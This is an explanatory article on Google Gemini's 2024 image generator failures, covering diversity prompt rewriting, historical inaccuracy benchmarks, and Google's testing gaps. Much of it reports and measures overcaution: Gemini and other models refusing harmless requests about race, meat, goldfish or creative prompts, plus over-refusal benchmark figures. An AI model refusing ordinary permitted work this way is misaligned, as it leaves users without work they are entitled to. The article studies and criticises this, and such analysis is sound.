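For example, if everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, the picture is correct for five of the seven groups. Its involved accuracy is 71%, and its diversity divergence is two sevenths, or 29%. Because correctly omitted groups count toward accuracy, even a poor picture can score well above zero, and a drop of a few points is a bigger change than it looks.

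The race results for DALL-E 3, in per cent, were:

| Instruction given to DALL-E 3 | Dominant accuracy | Involved accuracy | Involved F1 | Diversity divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity prompt | 77.4 | 64.9 | 60.0 | 19.0 |
| Bianchi prompt | 72.3 | 56.6 | 51.9 | 28.4 |
| Bianchi prompt, with facts from a language model | 80.0 | 66.1 | 60.8 | 22.0 |
| Bianchi prompt, with facts from Wikipedia | 78.2 | 68.6 | 62.9 | 15.0 |
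| Bansal prompt | 72.2 | 56.4 | 51.6 | 31.0 |
| Bansal prompt, with facts from a language model | 77.1 | 60.9 | 56.5 | 26.3 |
| Bansal prompt, with facts from Wikipedia | 81.1 | 69.5 | 63.3 | 14.4 |

Both diversity prompts lowered all three accuracy scores. Without a diversity prompt, DALL-E 3's pictures had an average of 1.3 racial groups too many, which is the divergence multiplied by seven. With one, they had 2.0 or 2.2 too many, depending on the prompt.

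The baseline was already too diverse, and OpenAI may be partly responsible. Wan and colleagues used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface with its default settings, and the farm scene shows that OpenAI's system could also add ethnicities to prompts sent that way. If it did so here, the experiment compared some added diversity with more of it, and understated the loss of accuracy. Errors by FairFace could also have inflated the count.

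Stable Diffusion's involved accuracy for race fell from 63.7% to 60.8% with one prompt and to 58.6% with the other, while DALL-E 3's fell by more than eight points. A larger drop for DALL-E 3 would be expected if it follows its prompts more closely.

The loss of accuracy was also far from universal. Averaged over the two prompts, DALL-E 3's pictures became more racially diverse in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. So the diversity prompts both increased racial diversity and reduced accuracy in about 35% of all race cases.

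The gender results need more caution. DALL-E 3's four scores with the Bianchi prompt are identical, to two decimal places, to Stable Diffusion's with the same prompt. This is almost certainly a copying error, which makes that row unreliable. It also affects the headline result, that diversity prompts increased divergence from the real level of diversity by an average of 181.66%. That figure exactly matches the average of DALL-E 3's four percentage increases, including the doubtful one. The increases for race were 50% and 63%. The average is so high because DALL-E 3's gender divergence started at only 5.2%, so a rise to about 21% counts as an increase of more than 300%. The Bansal prompt, whose row has no such problem, lowered involved accuracy for gender from 78.4% to 69.7%, so the effect on gender is probably real even though its average size is unreliable.

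### Giving the rewriter the facts

Wan and colleagues then tried to correct the images while keeping the diversity prompts. They had a language model describe who had taken part in the event and add this to the image prompt. The language model relied on its own knowledge in one version and on retrieved Wikipedia passages in the other.

Facts from Wikipedia raised involved accuracy for race from about 56.5% to 69%, above the baseline with no diversity prompt, and reduced the average number of surplus racial groups to about one. The language model's own knowledge helped less consistently. It raised involved accuracy slightly above the baseline with the Bianchi prompt, but left it four points below with the Bansal prompt.

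The test favoured the Wikipedia version, however, because Wan and colleagues had built the answer key from Wikipedia passages and retrieved the facts for the remedy with the same kind of search. Any mistake or omission in those passages would appear in both, so a picture that repeated it would score as correct. A rewriter handling ordinary requests would also have to recognise which ones were historical, whereas every case in DoFaiR named its event.

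A simpler remedy was to tell the language model to "think step by step" before writing the prompt. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for race but not for gender, where involved accuracy stayed at 70% to 72%, compared with 78.4% at the start. Wan and colleagues found that the model could correctly state in its reasoning that only men had taken part in an event and then, because of the diversity prompt, plan how to include women anyway. The Fairchild answer looks like the same failure, since the relevant knowledge was available there too but the instruction to vary people overrode it.

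Later work has found the same weakness in other prompt-based corrections. *FairImagen* (2025) tested several methods on roles that only men had historically held. Most still produced mainly men, but FairPrompt added women even where the prompt implied a man. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises both too little diversity and too much. Its test cases include a pope, who should be male, and a maharaja, who should be Indian. A developer who measures only whether images have become more varied can't detect when they have become too varied.

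Adding facts to the prompt requires another call to a language model for each request, and perhaps a search. OpenAI had already rejected a second rewriting step for DALL-E 3, partly because it would slow the product down. Stable Diffusion also failed to produce meaningful pictures from the longer prompts.

### What the rule leaves unexplained

An unconditional rule explains the popes and the soldiers, but it doesn't easily explain why Gemini overrode people who asked for someone white. Such a rule is usually meant to fill in what the user left out, but CNN specified race when it asked for a white farmer. An earlier request, which Know Your Meme traced to the discussion site Reddit, also made race clear. On 9 February, a Reddit user posted Gemini's response to "a blonde-haired, blue-eyed, Scandinavian woman", which showed a woman who was not white. DALL-E drew a white woman from the same prompt.

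The simplest explanation is that Google's instruction covered every picture of a person and made no effective exception for traits the user had specified. The rewriter would then add "of various ethnicities" to a description that already contained "white", and the image couldn't match both. But broad wording alone doesn't explain what Gemini did, because OpenAI's instruction was also written to cover all images with people, and its system got the Scandinavian woman right at least once.

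Gemini's reference to the ethnicities "you mentioned" suggests another possible explanation, that Google's addition reached the language model as though the user had written it. A request for a white farmer would then have looked like two conflicting requests from the same person, and the model could not have distinguished the real one from Google's default. This would explain why Gemini sometimes failed to follow an explicit request, but not why the default took precedence.

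It also wouldn't explain why some groups fared better than others. A rule that overrides the stated race, whatever it is, should produce couples of various races as often when the user asks for a Chinese couple as when the user asks for a white one. Yet in the "glamour shot" requests that users shared, Gemini drew a Chinese couple and refused to draw a white one. That difference must come from something else, perhaps how the language model classified requests as sensitive.

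Raghavan treated the overrides as errors but grouped them with the historical mistakes, which need a different fix. Historical pictures require the rewriter to infer from a date or title who was there, whereas a request for a white farmer only requires it to leave the word "white" unchanged.

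## Why Gemini refused ordinary requests

Gemini gave CNN the wrong picture when asked for a white farmer, and it refused many other users' requests for pictures of white people. Raghavan blamed the refusals on a second fault, separate from the tuning for variety. He said Gemini had become too cautious "over time". This is usually called over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. His explanation fits most of the refusals better than the rival explanation, prompt rewriting, but Google never said what had changed.

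### What Gemini refused, and how consistently

The Washington Times (2024) reported on 22 February that Gemini drew Black, American Indian and Asian people on request but refused to draw white people. Krawczyk acknowledged "an apparent oversight". When the Daily Dot requested images of a white person and of a Black person, Gemini refused both, with the explanation that it could not create images "based solely on someone's race or ethnicity". Both reports may be accurate, since the requests were worded differently and Google was changing the product that week.

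Gemini also refused some requests that did not mention race. It would not imitate Norman Rockwell, the American illustrator known for scenes of small-town life. The blogger Joanne Jacobs quotes its objection that his paintings "often presented an idealized version of American life". When asked for an "ideal nuclear family", Gemini replied that the concept could be harmful when it excluded other kinds of family. The New York Times opinion column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024) mentions users who could get pictures of Lenin but not of Hitler.

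The chatbot also refused harmless writing tasks. According to the technology newsletter Stratechery, it would not help promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or help sell a goldfish. Some of these problems were easy to reproduce and others were not. The statistician Nate Silver asked whether Musk or Hitler had done more harm and got the same evasive answer as other users. Gemini refused to write one job advertisement on some attempts and wrote it on others. By Tuesday 27 February, it would write a birthday toast for Jeff Bezos that it had earlier declined to write, and it called the Musk and Hitler comparison offensive instead of weighing it. It still would not recommend eating more meat.

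If Gemini refused a request and then accepted it on a second attempt, Google may have fixed something, or the answers may only have varied. Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect whether a chatbot refuses. *The Violation State* (2026) tested a chatbot that also generates images. In conversations where the chatbot had already blocked a request as a policy violation, it refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests, including every request for a coffee cup. In fresh conversations, it refused none of 40. Gemini may not have worked this way in 2024, but a screenshot of one reply can't rule it out because it doesn't show what the user had asked before.

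### How a system comes to refuse harmless requests

Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests mostly by example. They show the model good refusals, or reward the answers that human raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Harmful requests in these examples tend to contain certain words, so the model may learn to react to the words rather than the intent. A model trained not to help anyone kill a person might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

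Words for social groups can also trigger refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, quote a message whose writer was proud to be Jewish and called Judaism "my heritage and my identity". Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, declined to respond in a way that "may be perceived as discriminatory". Stratechery, guessing from outside Google, blamed "over-aggressive RLHF" for Gemini's behaviour. That would explain why Gemini warned about stereotypes when someone asked for a picture of a family.

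A separate filter can also block a request that the language model would have accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic have added such filters to recent products. In tests for *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which assesses AI tools for designing interactive stories, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rejected four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content". Some of the refused prompts worked on a second attempt, and others worked after the researchers added that the content was fictional.

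A filter of this kind typically gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests, but when harmful requests are rare, most of the additional refusals fall on harmless ones. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a developer lowers the threshold to raise the share of harmful requests it blocks from 80% to 90%. Suppose the share of harmless requests it blocks rises from 1% to 5%. For a million requests, these invented figures give:

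| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked (of 1,000) | Harmless requests blocked (of 999,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 9,990 |
| Lower | 900 | 49,950 |

The change stops 100 more harmful requests and 39,960 more harmless ones, or about 400 harmless requests for each harmful one. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, and $\Delta T$ and $\Delta F$ are the increases in the shares of harmful and harmless requests blocked, the ratio is

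$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\Delta F}{\Delta T}$$

A developer could easily miss this. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same change would block 100 more harmful requests and only 40 more harmless ones, which looks like a good tradeoff.

Google's hurried fixes after launch were a third cause. On 21 February, the day of Google's first statement, Robertson found that the desktop version of Gemini "resolutely refused" to draw German soldiers, Nazi officials or "an American president from the 1800s". Another Verge reporter could not get it to draw Vikings. These subjects were similar to those of the pictures that had embarrassed Google, and a nineteenth-century president is a harmless subject. The most likely explanation is that Google had started blocking whole topics. The mobile app still drew German soldiers, perhaps because the block had not reached it.

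### Prompt rewriting or a separate growth in caution

On the day of the pause, before Raghavan's post, Casey Newton of Platformer gave a different explanation from Raghavan's. He wrote that Gemini's apparent refusal to generate white men came from rewriting prompts to add diversity, and he suspected "a bug rather than a policy choice". He seems to have counted pictures of other people, such as the German soldiers, as refusals too. Rewriting explains those pictures, but it is less clear whether it explains replies with no picture.

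If Google's instructions told the language model to vary the people in every picture, the model might have treated a request for only white people as something to avoid. Gemini's reply about the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor supports this explanation a little, because it combined a refusal with an offer of diversity. But, as with the overridden requests, an instruction to vary people should conflict with any single race that a user specifies. The Daily Dot's result fits that prediction, while The Washington Times' result and the "glamour shot" requests do not.

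The rewriting of image prompts also cannot explain why Gemini refused to write about meat or goldfish. Raghavan's post covered only images, but general caution in the language model could have affected both images and text. The cause of the Rockwell refusal is less clear. Gemini objected partly to how his paintings treated race, so an instruction about diversity may have contributed.

Another possibility is that a filter blocked the rewritten descriptions. Solana reports in *Google's Culture of Fear*, based on interviews with Google employees, that a small language model rewrote the request and the image stage then checked the new descriptions for things such as self-harm, children and real people. It also checked the finished pictures. The article is hostile to Google and its sources are anonymous. If this outline is right, a filter that blocked any mention of race would have blocked the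 system's own rewrites, one of which specified "an Asian auto mechanic". A filter could have blocked only "white", but nothing in Solana's description suggests this.

The form of the replies also suggests that the language model, rather than a filter, refused the requests. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, distinguishes system-level refusals, where the user gets an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it declines. Gemini's replies about Rockwell and about race gave reasons suited to the request, so they look like model-level refusals. This isn't conclusive, since a chatbot can write an explanation after a filter has blocked something, and the reason it gives may not be the real one.

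Raghavan's account is therefore more likely for most of the refusals, although the two faults may have been connected. A company worried about offensive pictures of racial groups might both tell its model to vary the people it depicts and train it to handle requests that mention race cautiously.

Raghavan's phrase "over time" is the least clear part of the explanation. It could refer to the months before launch, the three weeks after it, or the last few days, when Google appears to have been blocking topics. A language model's weights don't change because people use it, so if the product became more cautious, Google must have changed the model, its instructions or its filters.

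The evidence that Gemini changed after launch is slight. On 9 February it answered the request for a Scandinavian woman with a picture, and by 21 February it was refusing many requests for white people. But CNN's request for a white farmer, near the end, also got pictures. A later complaint on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, shows how a new version of a model might produce such a change. The developer's app helped survivors of rape and other trauma write accounts for the police or a therapist. It worked until a new preview of Gemini Pro began refusing to engage, even with every filter turned off.

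Google could settle the question by running the same requests with and without the instruction to vary people. If Gemini still refused to draw white couples without the instruction, Newton's explanation would be wrong. Comparing a dated list of changes to the model, its instructions and its filters with the daily refusal rate would show what "over time" meant. Outsiders could have tested part of this while the feature was running by changing only the racial word in a prompt and starting a new conversation each time. They would have needed about 40 attempts with each word to reliably detect a difference between refusal rates of 30% and 60%.

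### How researchers measure over-refusal

A text-only test for over-refusal already existed when Gemini launched. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 hand-written safe prompts that sound dangerous, in ten categories, along with similar prompts that are unsafe. OR-Bench, from 2024, applied the idea to 80,000 prompts produced with language models. Researchers often have another model label each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses this method and counts both kinds of refusal.

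*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on public test suites and found the classic ones "close to saturated", so they no longer distinguish well between the best models. But over-refusal persists in specialised subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts from biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at benign prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. The benign set had only 12 prompts, each tried five times, so those rates are weak evidence about biology questions in general.

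In a much larger audit, Al Hasan and Biswas ran 21 text models with publicly available weights, none of them Gemini, on four benchmarks and collected more than 7.1 million responses. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%. Models that refused more harmless prompts were no less likely to comply with harmful ones (the correlation was −0.03). Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones, so a model can be safe without Gemini's kind of caution.

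The audit also found that refusal rates depended on the group mentioned. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. A model can therefore treat racial groups unequally even though its developer, as far as anyone knows, never asked for that.

For image generators, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, built the first large benchmark of over-refusal, and cited the reports about Gemini as a reason for doing so. It has 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, such as violence, privacy and discrimination. A language model wrote the prompts, mostly by converting text requests from an earlier dataset, and a second step removed any that seemed harmful. Cheng and colleagues then kept the prompts that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. They tested the image generators on 1,800 of these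 and on 1,785 harmful counterparts:

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL-E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Because the prompts were chosen to provoke refusals, these rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. The comparison between the two versions of DALL-E 3 is more informative. Both used the same image model, but the ChatGPT version refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to stricter filters for the general public. Imagen 3, the successor to the model behind Gemini's 2024 pictures, refused 68% of the harmless prompts in the sexual category but only 13% of those about discrimination. Cheng and colleagues tested Imagen 3 without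 the Gemini chatbot, so these rates don't show how the full product would have behaved.

Unlike the text audit, *OVERT* found that safety and over-refusal rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.90. One reason may be that a text model can answer a harmful request safely, by correcting or redirecting the user, while an image generator mostly has to draw the picture or refuse. Some refusals still made little sense. Two systems, the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3 and FLUX, refused more harmless prompts about illegal activities than harmful ones. For example, a harmless prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes was refused, while its harmful counterpart, for a realistic scene of smugglers planning them, was accepted.

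Results for recent Gemini image models vary widely with the request. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) asked two models to make AI-generated faces look Hispanic, Asian, Black or white, and gay or straight. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused only five of 8,016 requests after repeated attempts, so the word "white" did not generally trigger refusals. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini refused between 17% and 30%, depending on the set of faces.

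A newer Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, also called Nano Banana 2, returned no picture for 21.2% of the neutral prompts in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. The rate was 44.0% for prompts about race and 29.9% for those about religion. GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of the neutral prompts. Nano Banana 2 failed to return a picture on all three attempts for some prompts, including "Bangladesh's social environment toward women" and one about a bartender taking an order. Some of these failures may not have been refusals, because the wording can sound like a request for a written description, and the model sometimes answered with text in the chat interface.

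Error messages don't always show whether a model refused a request or failed for another reason. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) found that the original Nano Banana had no error code for blocked content. It returned "unknown" for prompts that other models had refused on content grounds, so the researchers had to treat that code as a refusal.

Nano Banana 2 refused requests for pictures that could do harm far less often. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tests models on requests for images that aren't overtly harmful but would help someone planning misuse. The model refused 2.99% of them, about a seventh of the rate for the neutral prompts. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, but this contrast would be expected if the model reacts more to sensitive words than to what a picture could be used for.

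## What Google's reviewers tested before release and what they missed

Google's review did not stop the wrong pictures or the needless refusals. Google did not publish its reviewers' prompts or results, so the evidence comes mainly from employees, most of them anonymous, who spoke to journalists, and from a few official statements. This evidence suggests that reviewers looked for racist stereotypes and offensive pictures, and paid much less attention to whether the people in a picture suited its setting.

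### The testers' warnings

The closest look at the testing comes from Wired's article "Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI". According to the summary in Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), some employees tried an uncensored version of the image generator before release and found serious problems. One anonymous former employee told Wired that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. The testers asked for more time to fix such problems and urged the product team to block all pictures of people, fearing that the tool would portray people insensitively.

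The finding is believable because Bianchi and colleagues had seen similar associations in Stable Diffusion. Blocking pictures of people would have prevented most of what followed, though apparently not for the reason the testers had in mind. Google blocked them on 22 February, three weeks after launch.

The "uncensored" version may have lacked the instructions that Google added to the image model, or it may only have had its filters off. If the instructions were missing, the testers saw the stereotypes that an instruction to vary people should correct, but none of the effects of the instruction itself. Their reports could then have been accurate without mentioning images like the one of an Asian woman in German uniform.

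Android Authority suggests Google "seemed to veer too far in the other direction following this feedback". If so, the correction came late and Google had little time to test it. But one of Solana's anonymous sources, close to the safety work, said the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity, which sounds more like a long-standing project than a last-minute patch. Google may have strengthened an existing instruction after the testers complained, but no source says so.

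Wired's harsher claims concern the launch of Bard in early 2023, when the product was a text chatbot. Sissie Hsiao, who led the Bard team, told Wired that Google gave the team 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT. About 80,000 people helped with testing. Google's responsible innovation team normally took months to test an AI system, but the company pushed for a shorter review, and reviewers could not keep up with new models and features even when they worked evenings and weekends. Wired reported that when people raised concerns to delay the launch, Google overruled them.

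Google denied this, telling Wired that no team with a role in approving or blocking the launch had recommended against it. The denial is narrower than the accusation, because individual reviewers outside those teams may have objected. The dispute shows at most that Google had hurried an earlier review. It is not evidence that anyone overruled a warning about historical pictures a year later.

### Separate parts and separate teams

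The Verge's Alex Heath also blamed haste. Around the time of the failure, he concluded from unnamed Google sources that the bad responses "slipped through testing because everyone felt rushed to ship". He repeated this in a newsletter that Techyes' *How Google is changing to compete with ChatGPT* (2024) reproduces. As an example, he said that Gemini itself did not draw the pictures because Google had "tacked on" an older text-to-image model to release the feature faster.

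Calling Imagen 2 "older" is misleading, because Google introduced it in December 2023, the same month it put its Gemini Pro language model into Bard. Heath's observation that the two models were separate is more useful, because each part of such a system can pass its own tests while the combination fails. The fault appeared only when the two models worked together. A reviewer who tested Imagen 2 alone would probably have seen plausible medieval English people, as Tom's Guide did with ImageFX, and one who read only the language model's descriptions might have found nothing offensive in them.

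Google publicly described testing only one of those parts, the image model. Its launch-day statement about "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming" comes from its description of how it built Imagen 2. Google's *Bard's latest updates*, which announced the chatbot's new feature, lists a watermark, guardrails and filters for named people, but mentions no tests. Google may well have tested the whole product too, but the image model probably wasn't the source of the historical errors.

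Heath's sources described a lack of alignment between Hassabis's researchers, who built the models, and Raghavan's search organisation, which put them into products. Hsiao's product group reported to Raghavan.

A former high-level employee gave a more damaging account to Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, on condition of anonymity. According to the employee, the generative AI team did not have to work with the fairness specialists, who had different bosses. Reviewers could ask a product team to test for fairness, but the team could refuse. Staff assigned reviews through a system called Case Assessment and Operation Sync, or CHAOS, which was just a Google form. It set no deadline unless someone specified an upcoming launch, and it sent no alerts, so a review could wait while the person responsible was out of the office. Some reviewers had no technical background. The former employee also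 said that the risk assessment had changed from how a model might affect users to what risk it posed to the business.

Google replied that these were "old claims" from a single former employee and misrepresented how it launches AI products. The article's most serious accusation came from the same source and again concerned the Bard chatbot, not the image tool. The source said that reviewers had judged Bard unsafe and that a director edited their answers before passing the product to senior management. The director defended the decision by saying that Bard was a preview, so the usual review steps did not apply.

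The claim that teams could decline a test has some indirect support. Solana's sources also described isolated teams, and said that Google lost or ignored other teams' attempts to help with Gemini. But those sources are anonymous too, and some of the same people may have talked to several journalists. Stronger support comes from *Building for our AI future*, an April 2024 note to staff in which Google's chief executive, Pichai, wrote that the company was "standardizing launch requirements for AI-powered features". Google would hardly have needed to do this if every team already had to pass the same tests.

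Brin is the only named insider who directly blamed the testing, which he called not thorough. In the remark Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, he did not say whether reviewers had too little time, tried too few prompts or tried the wrong ones.

Solana reported instead that people had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch. If that is true, the review did not miss the fault, and Google released the feature knowing about it. Solana attributed the claim to people close to the project and showed no document. The claim is hard to reconcile with Heath's report that the bad responses slipped through, unless the warning never reached the people who approved the launch, which is possible in a company as divided as both writers describe. The team may also have known that Gemini added variety too freely but never measured how often this ruined a historical picture. Such a general warning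 would be easy to set aside when the known alternative was a model that draws dark-skinned people for "rapist".

### Tests that look in one direction

The employees who spoke to Wired worried about racist stereotypes. Google's launch posts listed violent, offensive and sexual pictures, and pictures of named people, much the same dangers that Raghavan later called "traps". Neither the testers nor Google is known to have mentioned the danger of pictures showing too many kinds of people.

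Margaret Mitchell argued in Time that Google had prepared for the risk of showing too many white people but not for the opposite error. She thought the developers were right to foresee the first risk, and that they did so partly because it was such an obvious public relations disaster. Google had faced a similar one in 2015, when its photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. In her view, Google lacked an analysis of foreseeable use, which lists what people will ask for, including mistaken and malicious requests, and sets out what the system should do with each. For Gemini, that would have meant working out whether a user wanted a historical picture or a varied one. Mitchell guessed that the people best at this kind of analysis had too little power at Google. She knows the field well, but Google had dismissed her years earlier, so she was judging its product from outside and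 had reason to be critical.

A test for too little diversity sets a floor. If $d(c)$ is the variety of people in the pictures that a system draws for a context $c$, the system passes when

$$d(c) \ge t$$

for some threshold $t$. More variety can never make it fail. A test that catches errors on both sides needs a target for each context, $d^*(c)$, and a limit on the distance from it:

$$|d(c) - d^*(c)| \le \varepsilon$$

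This is much more work, because every context needs its own target, whereas a floor needs a single number.

A harmful correction can look good in testing. In an invented example, reviewers try 1,000 requests, of which 980 leave open what the people look like and 20 name a subject that determines it, such as a medieval pope. Before the correction, the system draws varied people for 20% of the open requests and gets all 20 of the others right. Afterwards, it draws varied people for 95% of the open requests but gets 13 of the other 20 wrong.

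| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that produced varied people | 196 of 1,000 | 944 of 1,000 |
| Requests that produced suitable people | 216 of 1,000 | 938 of 1,000 |
| Fixed settings that produced suitable people | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The test in the top row checks for errors in only one direction, so it counts the 13 new errors as successes. The test in the middle row checks both directions and counts them as errors, but it still shows an enormous improvement because the open requests outweigh the rest. Only a separate score for the fixed settings reveals the damage. Besides using a fairer definition of success, reviewers therefore had to suspect that historical requests were worth scoring separately.

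Reviewers can miss needless refusals in much the same way. A reviewer looking for harmful pictures finds nothing to object to when the system draws no picture, so a system that refuses more requests seems safer.

### How many requests a test needs

Could ordinary testing have found the historical errors by luck? That depends on how often people ask for such pictures and how many requests the testers try. Suppose that a share $s$ of ordinary requests name a setting with a fixed make-up, and that a share $f$ of those go wrong. The chance that $n$ random requests include no failure at all is

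$$(1 - sf)^n$$

If the testers instead choose $m$ prompts because they name such a setting, the chance is

$$(1 - f)^m$$

and $s$ drops out. For $f$, take the 65.6% from the earlier invented example of an even draw. Google never released the real values of $s$ or $f$, so these results are only illustrative:

| Test | Chance of seeing no failure if $s$ = 2% | Chance of seeing no failure if $s$ = 0.5% |
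|---|---|---|
| 100 random requests | 27% | 72% |
| 300 random requests | 2% | 37% |
| 5 chosen historical prompts | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Testing five well-chosen prompts takes a few minutes and works better than testing 300 random ones. Random testing also depends heavily on a number that a developer can only guess before launch.

Even these figures overstate how well random testing works, because a reviewer has to recognise a failure as well as see it. With $s$ at 2%, 100 requests produce 1.3 failures on average, and the chance of two or more is only 38%. A reviewer can easily dismiss one odd picture among a hundred as a common image generator mistake. If reviewers who are looking for racist stereotypes overlook half the failures, the chance that 100 random requests reveal nothing rises from 27% to 52%.

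The calculation holds only if each request fails independently and all historical requests fail equally often. Neither was quite true of Gemini, which handled group portraits of the Founding Fathers better than single ones. Five prompts of the same type could all have come out well, so a sensible tester would have varied them. Requests for a pope, a Viking, a senator, a German soldier and a single Founding Father would have made the problem hard to miss.

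A large team can still miss a rare failure if its members all type whatever occurs to them. Having more testers makes the failure more likely to turn up, but it may reach only one person, who may not report it. A few testers looking specifically for historical errors would not have needed much time to find them, so the rush to launch only partly explains the oversight. It explains why reviewers could not fix the problems they had found, but it explains less well why nobody spent ten minutes requesting images of popes.

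### Almost three quiet weeks

Users had the feature from 1 February, but the public uproar began only around the 20th, partly because access was limited. The feature worked only in English, and The Decoder reported that Google had restricted image generation to adults and excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Many of the people with the most reason to ask for an English king or a German soldier therefore couldn't use it.

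With the illustrative figures above, if 10,000 users each made ten requests, more than 1,200 would get at least one wrong historical picture, but only about 70 would get a second one that might make them suspect a pattern. Those who got only one would have no reason to think that strangers were having the same experience. In reality, interest in history is uneven, so a few enthusiasts would see the fault repeatedly while most people would never see it. Only Google could have examined everyone's requests, and there is no sign that it checked them for this fault.

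Users had complained earlier, as in a Reddit post of 9 February about a Scandinavian woman, so Google probably did not introduce the fault just before the uproar. Das's screenshots then showed people what to look for, and they switched from random prompts to subjects where a wrong picture was indisputable. According to Know Your Meme, a 20 February post showing Gemini's response to "Create an image of a pope" gained more than 85,000 likes in a day. Anyone who doubted it could request a pope or a Viking and would probably get a similar result within a few attempts. In about a day, users had run a test with chosen prompts that Google's reviewers had apparently not run.

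### Changes to the review

Google immediately responded by testing the subjects that had caused the trouble. The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024), a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, quotes an email asking trust and safety staff to volunteer for weekend stand-by so that Google could "activate rapid adversarial testing on high priority topics". At the time, Google was cutting fewer than ten jobs from a trust and safety group of about 250. One source said the cuts did not affect the members who worked directly on Gemini, and another said the broader team was overwhelmed with work. Google said the cuts were part of a long-planned reorganisation that would eventually let it add more trust and safety jobs.

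Some fixes followed individual complaints. Gemini had told one user that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. NPR found that by 28 February, Gemini answered the same question by describing the millions of deaths Stalin was responsible for. Asking the question again is an easy way to check such a fix, but it reveals little about how Gemini answers questions that nobody has posted.

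The lasting changes were organisational. In his February memo, Pichai had promised a better launch process and stronger testing, and in April he gave some details. Google moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, to be closer to where it built the models. It had already moved other responsibility teams into its central trust and safety group, where it was investing more in testing. It was also standardising its launch requirements and funding more red-teaming and broader evaluations of whether answers were "accurate and responsive to our users' prompts". Those evaluations come closest to addressing the gap in the original review, since a picture of a female pope is a poor response to the prompt even if it is inoffensive.

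In October 2024 Pichai also moved Hsiao's product group from Raghavan's organisation to DeepMind, making Hassabis responsible for both the models and the chatbot. Employees told Heath that one aim was to avoid another blunder like the images of racially diverse Nazis. Pichai gave other reasons in his memo, including better feedback between the teams and faster deployment of new models. The move ended the separation that Heath's sources had blamed, but it also put the people who build Gemini and the people who want to release it quickly under the same executive. Pichai did not mention a test for historical accuracy in either of his announcements, or say that a product team could no longer decline one.

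## How Google restored images of people, and where the fault recurred

Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in late August 2024, six months after switching it off and promising an improved version soon. The feature returned with a new image model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* announced an "early access version" in English for individuals and businesses that paid for Gemini. TechCentral.ie's *Google updates AI image generation tools after ‘inaccuracy’ incident* (2024) reported the change on 29 August.

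Free users waited longer than subscribers. On 11 October, PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported that free users could use Imagen 3 for anything except images of people, which required a $19.99 monthly subscription. 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* described the feature reaching free accounts after that date. The pause therefore lasted more than seven and a half months for them.

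Google still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. The rule on minors must have excluded many harmless requests, such as a portrait of a family with young children.

Google credited the return to technical improvements, better test sets, more red-teaming and "clear product principles". It spelled out one principle, "you remain in control of the creative process", meaning that a user who disliked a picture could tell Gemini what to change. This applies directly to the case of the white farmer, where the user had stated a race and Gemini did not follow it. It helps less with requests for a pope or a senator, where the user states no race or sex and expects the system to infer them.

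### How Google tested Imagen 3

In its technical report *Imagen 3* (2024), Google wrote that it had developed the model to follow the user's request as closely as possible. It also conceded that a model could comply with every safety policy by refusing everything, and that this "would obviously fail to serve the needs of a user".

For its main fairness test, Google generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions and had them sorted by apparent sex, age and skin tone, using the Monk scale for skin tone, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). A separate test used generic requests for people and counted how many of them produced only one kind of person. That count matters because a model that drew every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman could still produce equal numbers of men and women overall.

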